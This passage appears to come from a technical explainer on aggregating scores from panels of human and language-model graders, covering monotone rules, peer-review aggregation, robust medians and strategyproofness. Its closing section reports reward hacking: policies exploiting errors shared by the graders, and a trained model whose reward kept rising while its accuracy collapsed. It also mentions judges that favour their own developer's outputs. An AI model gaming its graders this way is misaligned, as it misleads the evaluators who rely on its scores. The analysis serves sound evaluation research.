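Without the constraint, an output with two 2s would score 2.9, and raising the second grader's grade to 3 would lower the score to 2.5. The score of an output with a 1 and a 3 would also fall, from 3.1 to 2.5, if the first grader raised the 1 to a 2. The isotonic fit replaces all three values with their average, 2.83. If labels for the same combination have a standard deviation of 1, drops of this size could easily be due to chance.

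The constraint gives only a range for the combination with no labels. The combination's value must be at least 2.2, because the grades 2 and 1 are lower, and at most 3.8, because the grades 3 and 2 are higher. The evaluator needs a further assumption to choose a value within that range.

As graders are added, combinations with no labels soon outnumber those with labels. Three graders on a five-point scale give 125 combinations, but five give 3,125, so 500 labels would leave at least 84% of the larger table empty. The monotone constraint also helps less, because only 15% of all pairs of combinations are comparable with five graders, compared with 42% with three. Graders tend to agree, so most labels fall on combinations of similar grades, and the table has the fewest labels where graders disagree, which is where the choice of rule matters most.

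### Models with fewer values to fit

An additive model gives each grader a curve and adds the results:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = c + s₁(x₁) + … + sₙ(xₙ).

Raising one grade changes only that grader's term, so the rule is monotone exactly when every curve is non-decreasing. The evaluator can fit the curves by cycling through the graders and running a one-variable isotonic regression for each on the residuals from the other curves.

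In the example with two graders, the least-squares additive fit adds 0.37 when the first grader's score rises from 1 to 2 and 1.39 when it rises from 2 to 3. The second grader's two steps add 0.58 and 0.50. All the steps are positive, so here the fit is monotone without any constraint. It also gives the empty combination a value of 3.38, under the assumption that a step by one grader adds the same amount whatever score the other gave.

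An additive model cannot represent rules in which one grade limits the effect of another, such as the minimum. It requires f(1, 1) + f(5, 5) to equal f(1, 5) + f(5, 1), but for the minimum the first sum is 6 and the second is 2.

A lattice model allows such interactions. It stores values for a few combinations of grades, often only those where each grade is either its lowest or its highest possible value, and interpolates between them. In *Interpretable Set Functions*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) first pass each input through its own curve, so the steps between grades need not be equal.

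Suppose a physician and a model both grade from 1 to 5, with equal steps. The corner values are 1 if both give a 1, 3 if the physician gives a 5 and the model a 1, 2 if the physician gives a 1 and the model a 5, and 5 if both give a 5. Raising the model's grade from 2 to 4 then adds 0.5 to the result when the physician gives a 1, and 1.0 when the physician gives a 5.

When only one grade changes, the interpolated result changes in proportion to a weighted average of the differences along the edges in that grader's direction. The lattice is therefore monotone if the value does not fall along any edge as the grade rises. Checking this requires 4 inequalities for two graders, 12 for three and 80 for five.

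| Model, five-point scale | Values to fit, three graders | Values to fit, five graders | When it is monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 125 | 3,125 | No value falls when one grade rises |
| Full table, interchangeable graders | 35 | 126 | No value falls when one grade rises |
| Lattice on the corners, with curves | 17 | 47 | No curve or edge goes down |
| Additive curves | 13 | 21 | No curve goes down |
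| Weighted sum with a constant | 4 | 6 | No weight is negative |

All of these models need a panel of fixed size. A set function accepts any number of scores. It transforms each score, averages the results and transforms the average:

f(x₁, …, x_M) = ρ((1/M) Σₘ φ(xₘ)).

If φ and ρ are both non-decreasing, so is f. The function f is the mean when φ and ρ both return their input unchanged, and the geometric mean when φ is a logarithm and ρ is an exponential. The function φ can also take other information about each score, such as which model gave it. For a true weighted average, φ has to return two numbers, the weighted score and the weight. A set function does not solve the problem of missing grades, because the average still rises if the harshest grader drops out.

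Cotter and colleagues built φ and ρ from curves and lattices. In one test, they predicted six months of sales for a luxury goods company's products from customer reviews, and required the prediction never to fall when a review's star rating rose. The fitted curve treated two stars as no better than one, and three as no better than four, so it mainly distinguished five stars from anything less.

The models were fitted on only 156 products and tested on 200 from a later period. The monotone model's average error was 7,502 sales, against 8,221 for a linear model and 8,323 for deep sets, a neural-network version of the same formula without the constraint. Deep sets had by far the lowest error on the products used for fitting, 562 against 3,054, so it had mostly memorised them. In another test, with 500,000 search queries, the best monotone model was right 64.6% of the time and deep sets 64.3%.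 The constraint seems most useful when labels are scarce, although the models compared also differed in other ways.

### Ten graders and fourteen simulated people

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) fitted rules to the scores of ten graders. Each grader was a language model with its own rubric, such as truthfulness, harmlessness, clarity, conciseness or creativity. The graders scored 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, and the researchers fitted the rules on 80% of these and tested them on the rest.

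The labels came from a language model rather than people. The model scored each answer as 14 different personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and the label was the score of one persona picked at random. The test therefore measures how well ten prompted models predict another prompted model, which may share their biases.

| Rule | R² (share of the variance in labels explained) |
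|---|---|
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten scores, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.498 |
| Best single grader, rescaled | 0.353 |

With about 400 test answers, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Comparing models on the same answers is more precise, but the gap between the neural network and the additive model is still negligible, so interactions between the graders apparently added little.

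The gain over the mean is also smaller than it looks. R² is lower when a rule predicts the wrong average or spread, even if it ranks the answers correctly. Sprejer and colleagues describe the linear regression as a line fitted to the plain mean or to the best grader. If the 0.544 is for the plain mean, more than half of the additive model's gain comes from a new slope and intercept, which cannot change how the mean ranks the answers.

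Much of the unexplained variance came from the labels. When the target was the average of all 14 personas instead of a randomly chosen one, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695. For single personas, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

Neither learned rule had to be monotone. The additive model used smooth curves with a penalty on complexity, and Sprejer and colleagues mention no requirement that the curves increase. The neural network's weights could be positive or negative. It would be monotone if each hidden unit's incoming weights had the same sign as its outgoing weight, but the training didn't require this. The results therefore don't show how requiring monotonicity would have affected accuracy. An evaluator can measure this by fitting the additive model with and without the constraint and comparing the errors on held-out labels.

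The constraint is also harder to justify here than on an ordinary panel, because the graders scored different criteria. A reader may prefer a moderately detailed answer to a very detailed one, so a higher score for explanatory depth can indicate a worse answer for that reader. The evaluator could require increasing curves for truthfulness and harmlessness and leave the curve for depth unconstrained.

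A grader's score can have no effect on a monotone rule's output, because a flat curve counts as monotone. In the additive model, truthfulness and instruction following were among the most important scores, and harmlessness was among the least important. Sprejer and colleagues measured importance by statistical significance, which depends on how often harmful answers occur in the data as well as on how much harm matters. If an evaluator wants harm to count, it is safer to set a separate minimum harmlessness score than to rely on the fitted curve.

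The researchers also distorted the graders' scores in five ways that kept their order. They made graders too harsh, too generous or too likely to give middling scores, or shifted all their scores up or down. The mean's R² fell by up to 40%, while that of the learned rules changed little, and the additive model was the most robust. Sprejer and colleagues explain that the learned rules estimate a correction for each grader during training. This works for distortions already present in the training data, but the correction is then fixed, so it cannot adjust if a grader becomes harsher later. Some of the mean's loss again came from errors in the level of its scores, not in their ranking.

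Faulty labels did more damage. With random noise of up to three points in 30% of the training labels, R² stayed above 0.50. When half the labels came from personas who scored consistently too high or low, or who compressed their scores into the range from 2 to 8, R² fell below 0.40. Random errors tend to average out during fitting, but the fitted rule reproduces consistent ones.

### Criterion scores in peer review

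Conference reviewers usually score a paper on several criteria and then give an overall recommendation. They weigh the criteria differently, since some care most about novelty and others about experiments. The organisers of the 2013 AAAI conference wrote a rule for this step, which said a paper deserved a strong acceptance if it had a 5 or 6 out of 6 on some criterion and no 1 on any. The rule is monotone, but it would strongly accept a clearly written paper that was below average in every other way, and many reviewers ignored it.

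Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, learn the rule from the reviews instead. They assume that each reviewer has a monotone rule in mind, and look for the single monotone function f that best fits everyone's recommendations. If reviewer i gives paper a the criterion scores xᵢₐ and the recommendation yᵢₐ, f minimises

{Σᵢ [Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ]^(q/p)}^(1/q).

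The number p controls how one reviewer's errors on different papers are combined, and q controls how the totals for different reviewers are combined. With p = q = 2, the method is isotonic regression over criterion scores. With p = q = 1, it minimises the total absolute error.

No correct recommendations exist to settle the choice, so Noothigattu and colleagues state three conditions. They apply to a simplified case in which every reviewer scores every paper and all reviewers agree on the criterion scores:

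- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, f gives it too.
- Efficiency: if one paper's sorted recommendations are at least as high as another's in every position, f does not rank it lower.
- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own recommendations by misreporting them.

Only p = q = 1 satisfies all three. For example, suppose p = 2 and q = 1, and three reviewers give one paper 2, 0 and 0 and another 0, 1 and 0. The first paper gets 0.25 and the second 0.30, although the first has the better set of recommendations. This happens because each reviewer's errors on the two papers are combined into a single distance, so a reviewer with a large error on one paper has less influence on the other paper's score.

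Least squares, p = q = 2, fails only strategyproofness. If two reviewers recommend 1 and 0, the result is 0.5, and the first reviewer can raise it to 1 by reporting 2. An evaluator whose reference labels come from experts with no stake in the result can therefore still use least squares. But absolute error also suits ordinal labels, because the fit depends only on the order of the recommendations.

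Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers submitted to the IJCAI conference in 2017. Reviewers had scored five criteria and an overall recommendation from 1 to 10. The fitted function differed from the reviewers' own recommendations by an average of 0.47 points. This gap is small partly because the function is flexible, with 100,000 possible combinations of criteria scores, and because the researchers measured the error on the same reviews they had used for fitting. If the conference had accepted the same number of papers by the new scores, it would have kept 79.2% of the papers it accepted and replaced about 135. The researchers consider the new list better because it reflects the whole community's priorities, but the data cannot show which papers deserved acceptance.

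Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, question how much the theorem supports the method. When all reviewers agree on the criterion scores, those scores have no effect on the result, and with p = q = 1 the function returns the lower median of each paper's recommendations. The theorem is then an argument for the median, whose weakness is that it can ignore a large change in one recommendation. For example, the recommendations 8, 8, 3 and 8 get the same result as 8, 8, 9 and 8. Barceló and colleagues propose that a paper with a strictly better set of recommendations should get a strictly higher score. Least squares meets this requirement, but they prove that no continuous rule can meet it together with consensus and strategyproofness.

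In practice reviewers do disagree on criterion scores, and then all three conditions fail as stated. Consensus and efficiency hold again if they apply only when the criterion scores agree or point the same way, but strategyproofness does not. The method can also jump. Suppose three reviewers score papers A and B on a single criterion:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A: criterion score, recommendation | 4.0, 4 | 5.1, 4 | 5.1, 4 |
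| Paper B: criterion score, recommendation | 5.0, 8 | 4.0, 4 | 6.0, 8 |

Reviewer 1 recommends an 8 for a criterion score of 5.0, while two reviewers recommend a 4 for 5.1. A monotone function can't return both, and returning 4 for each gives the smallest absolute error. Paper B's recommendations become 4, 4 and 8, with a median of 4. If reviewer 1 had given B a criterion score of 5.2 instead of 5.0, there would be no conflict and B's median would be 8.

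The organisers of AAAI 2022 reportedly used the method to find reviews whose recommendations did not fit their criterion scores. That seems safer than using it to decide which papers to accept. In evaluations of AI systems, keeping the fitted function fixed for later outputs removes part of the problem. A table of values can still jump between neighbouring combinations of scores, but interpolating in a lattice avoids these jumps.

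Barceló and colleagues also sketch a linear alternative, which fits non-negative weights for each reviewer, combines them across reviewers and applies the combined weights to the paper's combined criterion scores. This rule is monotone and continuous, but it no longer guarantees consensus, because a linear function cannot match every recommendation exactly.

### Weights that change from output to output

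A grader may be reliable on short answers and unreliable on long ones. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, Jury-on-Demand, that allows for this. A separate model for each grader uses features of the text, such as length, readability and topic, to predict how likely the grader's score is to be close to the human one. For each output, the system picks the graders with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by those predictions.

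Li and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, with ten language models as graders and human labels as the reference. It had the highest average correlation with the human labels on all six combinations of task and criterion. On whether answers were grounded in the documents, its Kendall's tau was 0.68, compared with 0.65 for fixed weights from a linear regression, 0.63 for the best single model and 0.58 for the plain mean. Its lead over the plain mean was larger on a dataset of answers judged for completeness, where the method scored 0.54 and the mean scored 0.38.

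The predictors detected real differences between graders. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave full marks to long answers that the documents did not support, and the system rarely chose it to grade long answers. But the predictors transferred only partly to new subject areas, so an evaluator would need labels from the same kind of task.

Jury-on-Demand is monotone for any one output because its weights depend on the text, not the scores. A higher score from a chosen grader always raises the average, and a higher score from any other grader has no effect. Monotonicity can fail between outputs, because their weights can differ. Suppose two graders give output A a 3 and a 5, and output B a 2 and a 4. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for A but 0.1 and 0.9 for B, A gets 3.2 and B gets 3.8, so B ranks first although both graders scored A higher. The same can happen when developers revise an answer,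 because the new text brings new weights. An evaluator can limit this by using the same weights within broad groups, such as all long answers, so that reversals occur only between groups.

*JudgeMoE* calculates its weights from the graders' own distributions over the grades, so monotonicity can fail even for a single output. Suppose one grader puts all its probability on a 5, another spreads its probability over several grades with a mean of 2, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted mean is 4.4. If the second grader then puts all its probability on a 3 and the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted mean drops to 3.8, even though the second grader's mean rose. The training doesn't rule out such a change in the weights.

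The way *JudgeMoE* pools the distributions creates another problem. It multiplies the graders' probabilities for each grade, after raising them to powers that depend on the weights:

qₖ ∝ Πⱼ pⱼₖ^(αⱼ/T),

where pⱼₖ is grader j's probability for grade k, αⱼ is the grader's weight and T is a constant that controls how sharp the result is. Suppose T = 1 and two graders have equal weights. One gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the grades 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The pooled mean is 1.63. If the first grader moves to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, its own mean rises from 2.0 to 2.4, but the pooled mean falls to 1.50. The second grader has ruled out a 3, so the probability that moved there is lost, and a 2 has lost support relative to a 1.

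The measured benefit of *JudgeMoE* depends on what it is compared with. With six graders of 7 to 12 billion parameters, it had an average rank correlation with people of 0.383 across ten test conditions, compared with 0.304 for the same kind of pooling with equal weights. Fixed weights that allowed for shared errors reached 0.341, and the confidence interval for *JudgeMoE*'s lead over them just included zero. After six more conditions, that lead averaged 0.025, which could still be due to chance.

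Adding a strong grader could even make the results worse. For translations, the specialised metric COMET had a correlation of 0.433 alone, but a learned panel that included it reached only 0.162. Fixed, non-negative weights fitted to labels are therefore a reasonable first choice. Weights that vary with the output lose monotonicity, so they are justified only if they bring a clear gain on held-out labels.

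### One grader with the whole rubric

A learned combination may also be unnecessary. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of grading with a language model. The simplest gives the model the whole rubric and asks for a score in one call. Criteria decomposition, the closest of the five to a learned rule, splits the rubric into smaller criteria and combines their scores with fitted weights.

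They compared scores from five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with experts' scores on four sets of responses. On the two sets where they tried decomposition, it had a higher error than the single rubric for all five models. With GPT-4.1, the average error on student essays was 13.6% of the scale with decomposition and 13.4% with the single rubric. On responses to harmful requests, the errors were 23.5% and 9.8%.

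This is evidence against splitting up a rubric without good labels, but not against panels, because every pipeline used only one grading model at a time. The researchers fitted the weights to 85 synthetic examples, which one model wrote and another checked, rather than to experts' scores. They suggest that both this method and their automatic prompt optimisation overfitted the synthetic data. The report's headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points is relative to weaker grading models, not to the more complex methods.

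Some models graded more accurately when asked about one checklist item at a time. On 48 biology questions with checklists of up to 22 items, this reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, and it also helped the two smaller GPT models. The larger GPT models did slightly better with the whole checklist at once. An evaluator who fits a rule to a panel should therefore also test a single strong model with the full rubric on the same expert labels, because the panel is worth its extra cost only if it is more accurate than that model.

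## Faulty and strategic graders

Some scores carry no information about the output, though the rules so far treat every score as at least weak evidence. A model may refuse to grade, or return text that the software cannot read and records as 0. A person may grade the wrong file. Graders with a stake in the result may give whatever score serves their interest. An evaluator who expects such scores needs to know how far a few of them can move the result when the other graders are sound.

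### Breakdown points

Statisticians measure how well a rule withstands bad scores by its breakdown point, the smallest share of scores that can move the combined score without limit if someone replaces them at will. For the mean of n scores it is 1/n, because one score is enough. If the software reads a 3 as 3,000, the mean of three graders rises by 999. One bad score can't move the median of three outside the range of the other two, but two bad scores can move it without limit. A trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest scores withstands k bad ones and breaks with k + 1.

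The geometric median extends the median to graders who each score several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each grader's scores form a vector, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to these vectors. With one attribute and an odd number of graders, it is the ordinary median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tug of war in which every grader pulls the result towards their own vector with the same force, however far away it is. A minority of faulty or strategic graders can't drag the result far from the sound graders' vectors, because at a distance the sound graders all pull back in nearly the same direction and outnumber them.

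| Rule | Bad scores needed, 3 graders | 5 graders | 9 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, minimum or maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean (drops one score at each end) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Geometric median | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Some writers, including Acharya and colleagues, use "trimmed mean" for a different rule, which drops the scores farthest from the mean. When this rule drops one of three scores, it averages the two that are closest together, so it isn't monotone, as an earlier example showed.

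### Faults in panels of language models

Acharya and colleagues propose RoPoLL, which replaces the mean of a panel's score vectors with their geometric median. They model faults with Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber. Grader i gives a sound score, which is right on average, with probability 1 − αᵢ, and otherwise gives a score from any distribution whatever. If the true score is q and grader i's faulty scores average μᵢ, the expected error of the mean of N graders is

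(1/N) Σᵢ αᵢ(μᵢ − q).

Adding graders doesn't reduce the bias in the mean score if they all fail in the same way. Suppose an output deserves a 3, and each grader's software records a 0 one time in ten and a 3 otherwise. The expected mean is 2.7 whether there are three graders or thirty.

Model graders sometimes give answers that the scoring software cannot read. Acharya and colleagues ran 13 open-weight models, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, on three sets of rated responses. On HelpSteer 2, where trained people had rated five attributes from 0 to 4, an average of 0.59% of the models' answers were unreadable. On HelpSteer 3, which covers several languages, the average was 3.38%, and the rate for the smallest model, Gemma-4B, was 33%. On UltraFeedback, whose reference labels come from GPT-4, the software could read every answer. The 33% is a rough figure because the released HelpSteer 3 data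 contain only 100 items.

The main tests added artificial faults at much higher rates. The researchers formed panels of three models. Each model's scores for an output had up to a 50% chance of being replaced with one of several kinds of bad score. The researchers then measured the root-mean-square error against the reference labels.

| Replacement for a grader's scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
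|---|---|
| All zeros, as after a parsing failure | Errors within about 0.3 of each other |
| The scale reversed (4 becomes 0) | Errors within about 0.3 of each other |
| Each attribute set at random to the lowest or highest score | 1.18 against about 1.45 (HelpSteer 2, 30% replaced) |
| Values centred 10 points above the truth, with very long tails | 9.2 against 4,951 (HelpSteer 2, 40% replaced) |
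| The true score plus moderate unbiased noise | The mean is slightly better |
| No replacement | Error higher by 0.9% (median) and at most 6.4% |

The last row shows that protecting against faulty or strategic graders makes the combined score only slightly worse when the panel has none. This agrees with the earlier finding that the median of a few sound scores is somewhat less precise than their mean.

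A simple model explains the small differences in the first row. Suppose three graders are exactly right except that each independently records a 0 with probability α. For a true score q, the mean squared error is q²(α + 2α²)/3 for the mean and q²(3α² − 2α³) for the median or geometric median. The median has the lower error only when α is below one in six. Above that rate, two graders fail on the same output too often, and the median is then 0 while the mean is still a third of the true score. At the average rates found on real outputs, the median is clearly better. With α = 3.38%, at least one of three graders fails on about 10% of outputs, but two or more fail on only 0.3% if failures are independent. A difficult language or a very long response could make several graders fail together.

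In the test with random extremes, the geometric median reduced the panel's error by 19% compared with the other rule. The panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, also beat Mistral-Large-3, a single model with 675 billion parameters and an error of 1.55. That comparison is less fair, because 30% of the single model's scores were replaced and it had no other graders to make up for them.

All these results come from injected faults, and Acharya and colleagues consider a large test on naturally occurring faults the most important next step.

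### Whether the mean's error is unbounded

Acharya and colleagues state in their ICML 2026 abstract that averaging "admits unbounded bias from even a single corrupted judge". Their proof requires scores outside the grading scale. To shift the expected mean by B points, they give one faulty grader the score q + NB/α, where q is the true score, N is the number of graders and α is the fault rate. With three graders, a 10% fault rate and a shift of one point, the faulty score is 30 points above the true one. On a scale from 0 to 4, software that checks the range would reject it.

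When every accepted score lies between 0 and 4, replacing one of three scores changes their mean by at most 4/3. If the two sound graders give 3 and the faulty one gives 0, the mean is 2, a serious error that can cause a good output to fail. If α is the average fault rate, the expected error is at most 4α.

The same check would prevent the most extreme result in the table. The long-tailed faults add 10 points to the true score, plus noise spread over twice the width of the scale. For an output that deserves a 3 on every attribute, each faulty score would land between 0 and 4 about 6% of the time, and fewer than one faulty vector in a million would have all five scores in range. The geometric median also did badly on this test. Its error of 9.2 exceeds 8.9, the largest possible distance between two vectors of five attributes scored from 0 to 4. With 40% of the scores replaced, two or more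 of the three graders are faulty on 35% of outputs, and no rule that relies on a sound majority can handle those outputs.

Natural faults were much milder than these. In the released data, all scores lie between −1 and 4 for HelpSteer 2 and between 1 and 5 for UltraFeedback. The all-zero scores occur because the software is set to record 0 when it can't read an answer. An evaluator can instead record the score as missing, ask the model again, and decide in advance what to do if that fails too. For the test without artificial faults, Acharya and colleagues dropped the natural failures.

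A range check does not catch a grader who gives every output a 4 or who gives random but valid scores. The median limits the effect of such a grader if the sound graders agree. Suppose two sound graders give a and b, with a ≤ b, and the third is faulty. The faulty grader can move the median anywhere from a to b, and the mean anywhere in an interval 4/3 wide. With whole grades, the faulty grader can move the median less than the mean only when the sound graders are at most one grade apart. If they give 1 and 4, the faulty grader can move the median anywhere from 1 to 4, but the mean only from 1.67 to 3.

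### The geometric median can fall when a score rises

The mean and the median can be applied to each attribute separately, and both are then monotone. The geometric median treats the attributes together. Acharya and colleagues see this as its advantage, because a faulty vector can look plausible on every attribute and still lie far from the other graders' vectors. Suppose two sound graders give (2, 3) and (3, 2) on two attributes and a faulty one gives (4, 4). The attribute-by-attribute median and the mean are both (3, 3). The geometric median is (2.79, 2.79), which is closer to the midpoint of the two sound vectors. On HelpSteer 3, where the score is a single number, this advantage disappears because the geometric median of three scores is the ordinary median.

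Treating attributes together also means that the combined score for one attribute can fall when a grader raises a score. Suppose three graders give the vectors (2.45, 2.69), (1.09, 1.09) and (4.43, 1.98), which could be averages over several runs. Their geometric median is very close to (2.5, 2.5). Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, state the condition that determines it. Unless the geometric median coincides with one of the graders' vectors, the arrows of length 1 that point from it towards each of them must add up to zero:

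| | Distance from the geometric median | Arrow of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.20 | (−0.26, 0.97) |
| Grader 2 | 1.99 | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Grader 3 | 2.00 | (0.97, −0.26) |

Now let the third grader raise the first score by a tiny amount ε, and let the geometric median move by (aε, bε). Each arrow turns a little, and the changes must also add up to zero. If a grader's vector moves by δ relative to the geometric median, an arrow u at distance d changes by

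(δ − (u·δ)u) / d.

Only the part of the movement at right angles to the arrow counts, and a nearby grader's arrow turns much more than a distant one's. Adding up the changes for all three graders gives one equation for each attribute:

5.00a + 1.13b = 0.034

1.13a + 1.05b = 0.126

The solution is a = −0.027 and b = 0.148. Raising the third grader's first score therefore lowers the combined first score slightly and raises the combined second score.

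The third grader's vector lies to the right of the geometric median and a little below it. Moving the vector further right makes its pull more horizontal and less downward, so the geometric median rises. The first grader's vector is so close to the geometric median that the geometric median can move easily only along the line toward that vector, which leads up and slightly to the left. If the third grader raises the first score from 4.43 to 5, the geometric median moves from (2.501, 2.499) to (2.485, 2.573).

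A fall of 0.016 would rarely matter, but the effect can be much larger. Here it is with whole grades on a five-point scale:

| Graders' vectors | Combined first score | Combined second score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3), (3, 1), (4, 4) | 2.63 | 2.79 | 2.71 |
| (2, 3), (3, 1), (4, 5) | 2.29 | 2.95 | 2.62 |

One grader raised one grade by a point and nobody lowered any, yet the overall average dropped. Taking the median of each attribute gives (3, 3) in both cases.

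The geometric median also adds up distances across attributes, so it needs an interval scale and treats a point of verbosity as equal to a point of correctness. An evaluator who wants a monotone rule should take the median of each attribute, which protects somewhat less against random extremes, and check the range of every score.

### Graders who want a particular result

A strategic grader, unlike a faulty one, chooses a score for its effect on the result. If the result is the mean, a grader can often move it closer to their own view by exaggerating. Suppose three graders think an output deserves 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, which gives a mean of 6. If the third grader reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 6.67. The first grader has the same incentive to report a lower score, and if both exaggerate, their scores will differ much more than their opinions do.

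The median of 4, 6 and 8 is also 6, but no grader can gain by misreporting. The third grader would leave the median unchanged with any report of 6 or more and lower it with any report below 6. Similarly, the first grader can only leave the median at 6 or raise it, and the second already has the result they want. This holds for any grader who, given two results on the same side of their own view, always prefers the closer one.

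For the median to remove the incentive to exaggerate, a panel needs an odd number of graders or a fixed choice between the two middle scores. If four graders think the score should be 2, 4, 6 and 8, the midpoint median is 5, and the grader who thinks 6 can get exactly 6 by reporting 8. Always using the lower of the two middle scores removes that incentive, but dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest doesn't. If five graders think 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the average of the middle three is 5. If the grader who thinks 6 reports 9 instead, the middle three become 4, 5 and 9, and their average is 6.

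In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules have the median's property. He considered rules that use only each grader's preferred result. If such a rule also treats the graders alike and never returns a score that all of them would want to move in the same direction, it is strategyproof exactly when it is the median of the n reported scores and n − 1 fixed scores, which the evaluator sets in advance. For three graders there are two fixed scores:

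| Fixed scores on a 1–5 scale | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Minimum |
| 1 and 5 | Median |
| 5 and 5 | Maximum |
| 3 and 3 | 3, unless all graders are above 3 or all below it; then the score nearest to 3 |

The evaluator can therefore be as cautious as the minimum without giving graders a reason to misreport. Every rule in Moulin's family is also monotone, since raising a number in a list never lowers the median. The theorem rules out the mean and the trimmed mean.

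Moulin's result ensures that graders report the score they want an output to receive, which may differ from what they believe about its quality. A reviewer who wants a friend's system to get a 10 will report a 10 under the median, and the rule only limits the effect. The result also applies to only one output at a time. Suppose a third grader gives output A a 6 and output B a 5, while the other two give A a 3 and an 8 and both give B a 7. The medians are 6 for A and 7 for B. If the third grader cares about which output ranks first, they can give A an 8 instead, which raises its median to 8 and puts it ahead of B.

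With several attributes, fewer rules are strategyproof. Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite a theorem for two attributes and an odd number of graders, each of whom wants the result to be as close as possible to their own vector in straight-line distance. Among rules that treat all graders alike and never return a result that could be improved for some without harming others, the strategyproof ones are exactly those that take the median along each of two perpendicular axes. The geometric median is not one of these rules, so a grader can sometimes gain by misreporting.

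A grader gains nothing by moving a vector directly away from the geometric median, because the result stays the same. To change the result, the grader has to change the vector's direction from the median. In the example with (2, 3), (3, 1) and (4, 4), the third grader can report (5, 4), but this only brings the result from 1.83 to 1.81 points away from (4, 4). El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which an honest report leaves the result about 15% farther from the grader's own view than the best misreport does, and they prove that the ratio of these two distances has no upper limit. Large gains require unusual sets of vectors, mostly ones in which the other graders disagree strongly on one attribute and hardly at all on the rest.

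They also prove a result for large groups. If the other graders' vectors are independent draws from one smooth distribution with at least five attributes, the possible gain stays below a fixed factor once there are enough graders. The factor depends on the distribution, and the theorem needs far more than three or nine graders. For small panels of people with a stake in the outcome, the median of each attribute is safer. A language model that favours its own developer's outputs affects the result in the same way as a person who does so on purpose, whether or not the model is reporting strategically. With either one on the panel, the median stays within the range of the other graders' scores.

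### Outputs optimised to please the panel

A rule's breakdown point measures its resistance to a minority of bad graders, not to outputs that mislead sound ones. If developers train a system to get high scores from a panel, or generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, they select for whatever the graders overrate. Suppose an output deserves a 2 but has features that lead all three graders to give it a 5. The mean, median, minimum and geometric median are then all 5, even though no grader is hostile.

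Robust rules still help against weaknesses that only a few graders have. If an output fools one of three graders, the mean rises, but the median can't exceed the higher of the other two scores, and the minimum rises only if the output fools all three. Under strong optimisation, though, these rules mainly direct the search towards weaknesses that more of the graders share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the case in which a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. They split each grader's error into a shared part and an individual part. Averaging reduces only the individual part. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and v is the variance of the panel's mean error, then the kept answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

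√(2v log K),

apart from any error that is the same for all K answers. Suppose each grader's error has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. For the best of 32 answers, the limit is 2.63 with one grader, 2.04 with five and 1.86 with infinitely many. The panel helps, but after the first few graders almost all the remaining error is shared.

To detect an error that all the graders share, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel, because the scores alone can't distinguish a shared error from a difference in true quality. If an output's true quality were higher by some amount and every grader's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Disagreement among the graders measures only their individual errors, so a panel that shares a misconception will look confident.

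Afrin and Shihab tested several rules on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five graders scored them. About 37% of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing by the plain mean found a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single grader, 10.8% for the minimum and 9.2% for CARE, which tries to separate quality from confounders. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. The test did not include the median, and correct answers were so rare that it could have missed modest differences between rules.

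Training applies more pressure than choosing among 32 answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on similar problems, with the graders' confidence that an answer was correct as the reward. With one grader, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. They then used four graders from different developers, one of them the model being trained. The reward became smoother, but after an initial improvement, accuracy again fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned a style of answer that most of the graders accepted whether or not the solution was right.

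The combining rule in that experiment averaged the logarithms of the graders' probabilities, which gives low probabilities a lot of influence. If three graders put the probability of a correct answer at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 0.29. A single very low probability would have removed most of the model's reward, so the late gains must have come largely from answers that no grader scored very low. The four graders were small, and stronger ones would probably take longer to fool.

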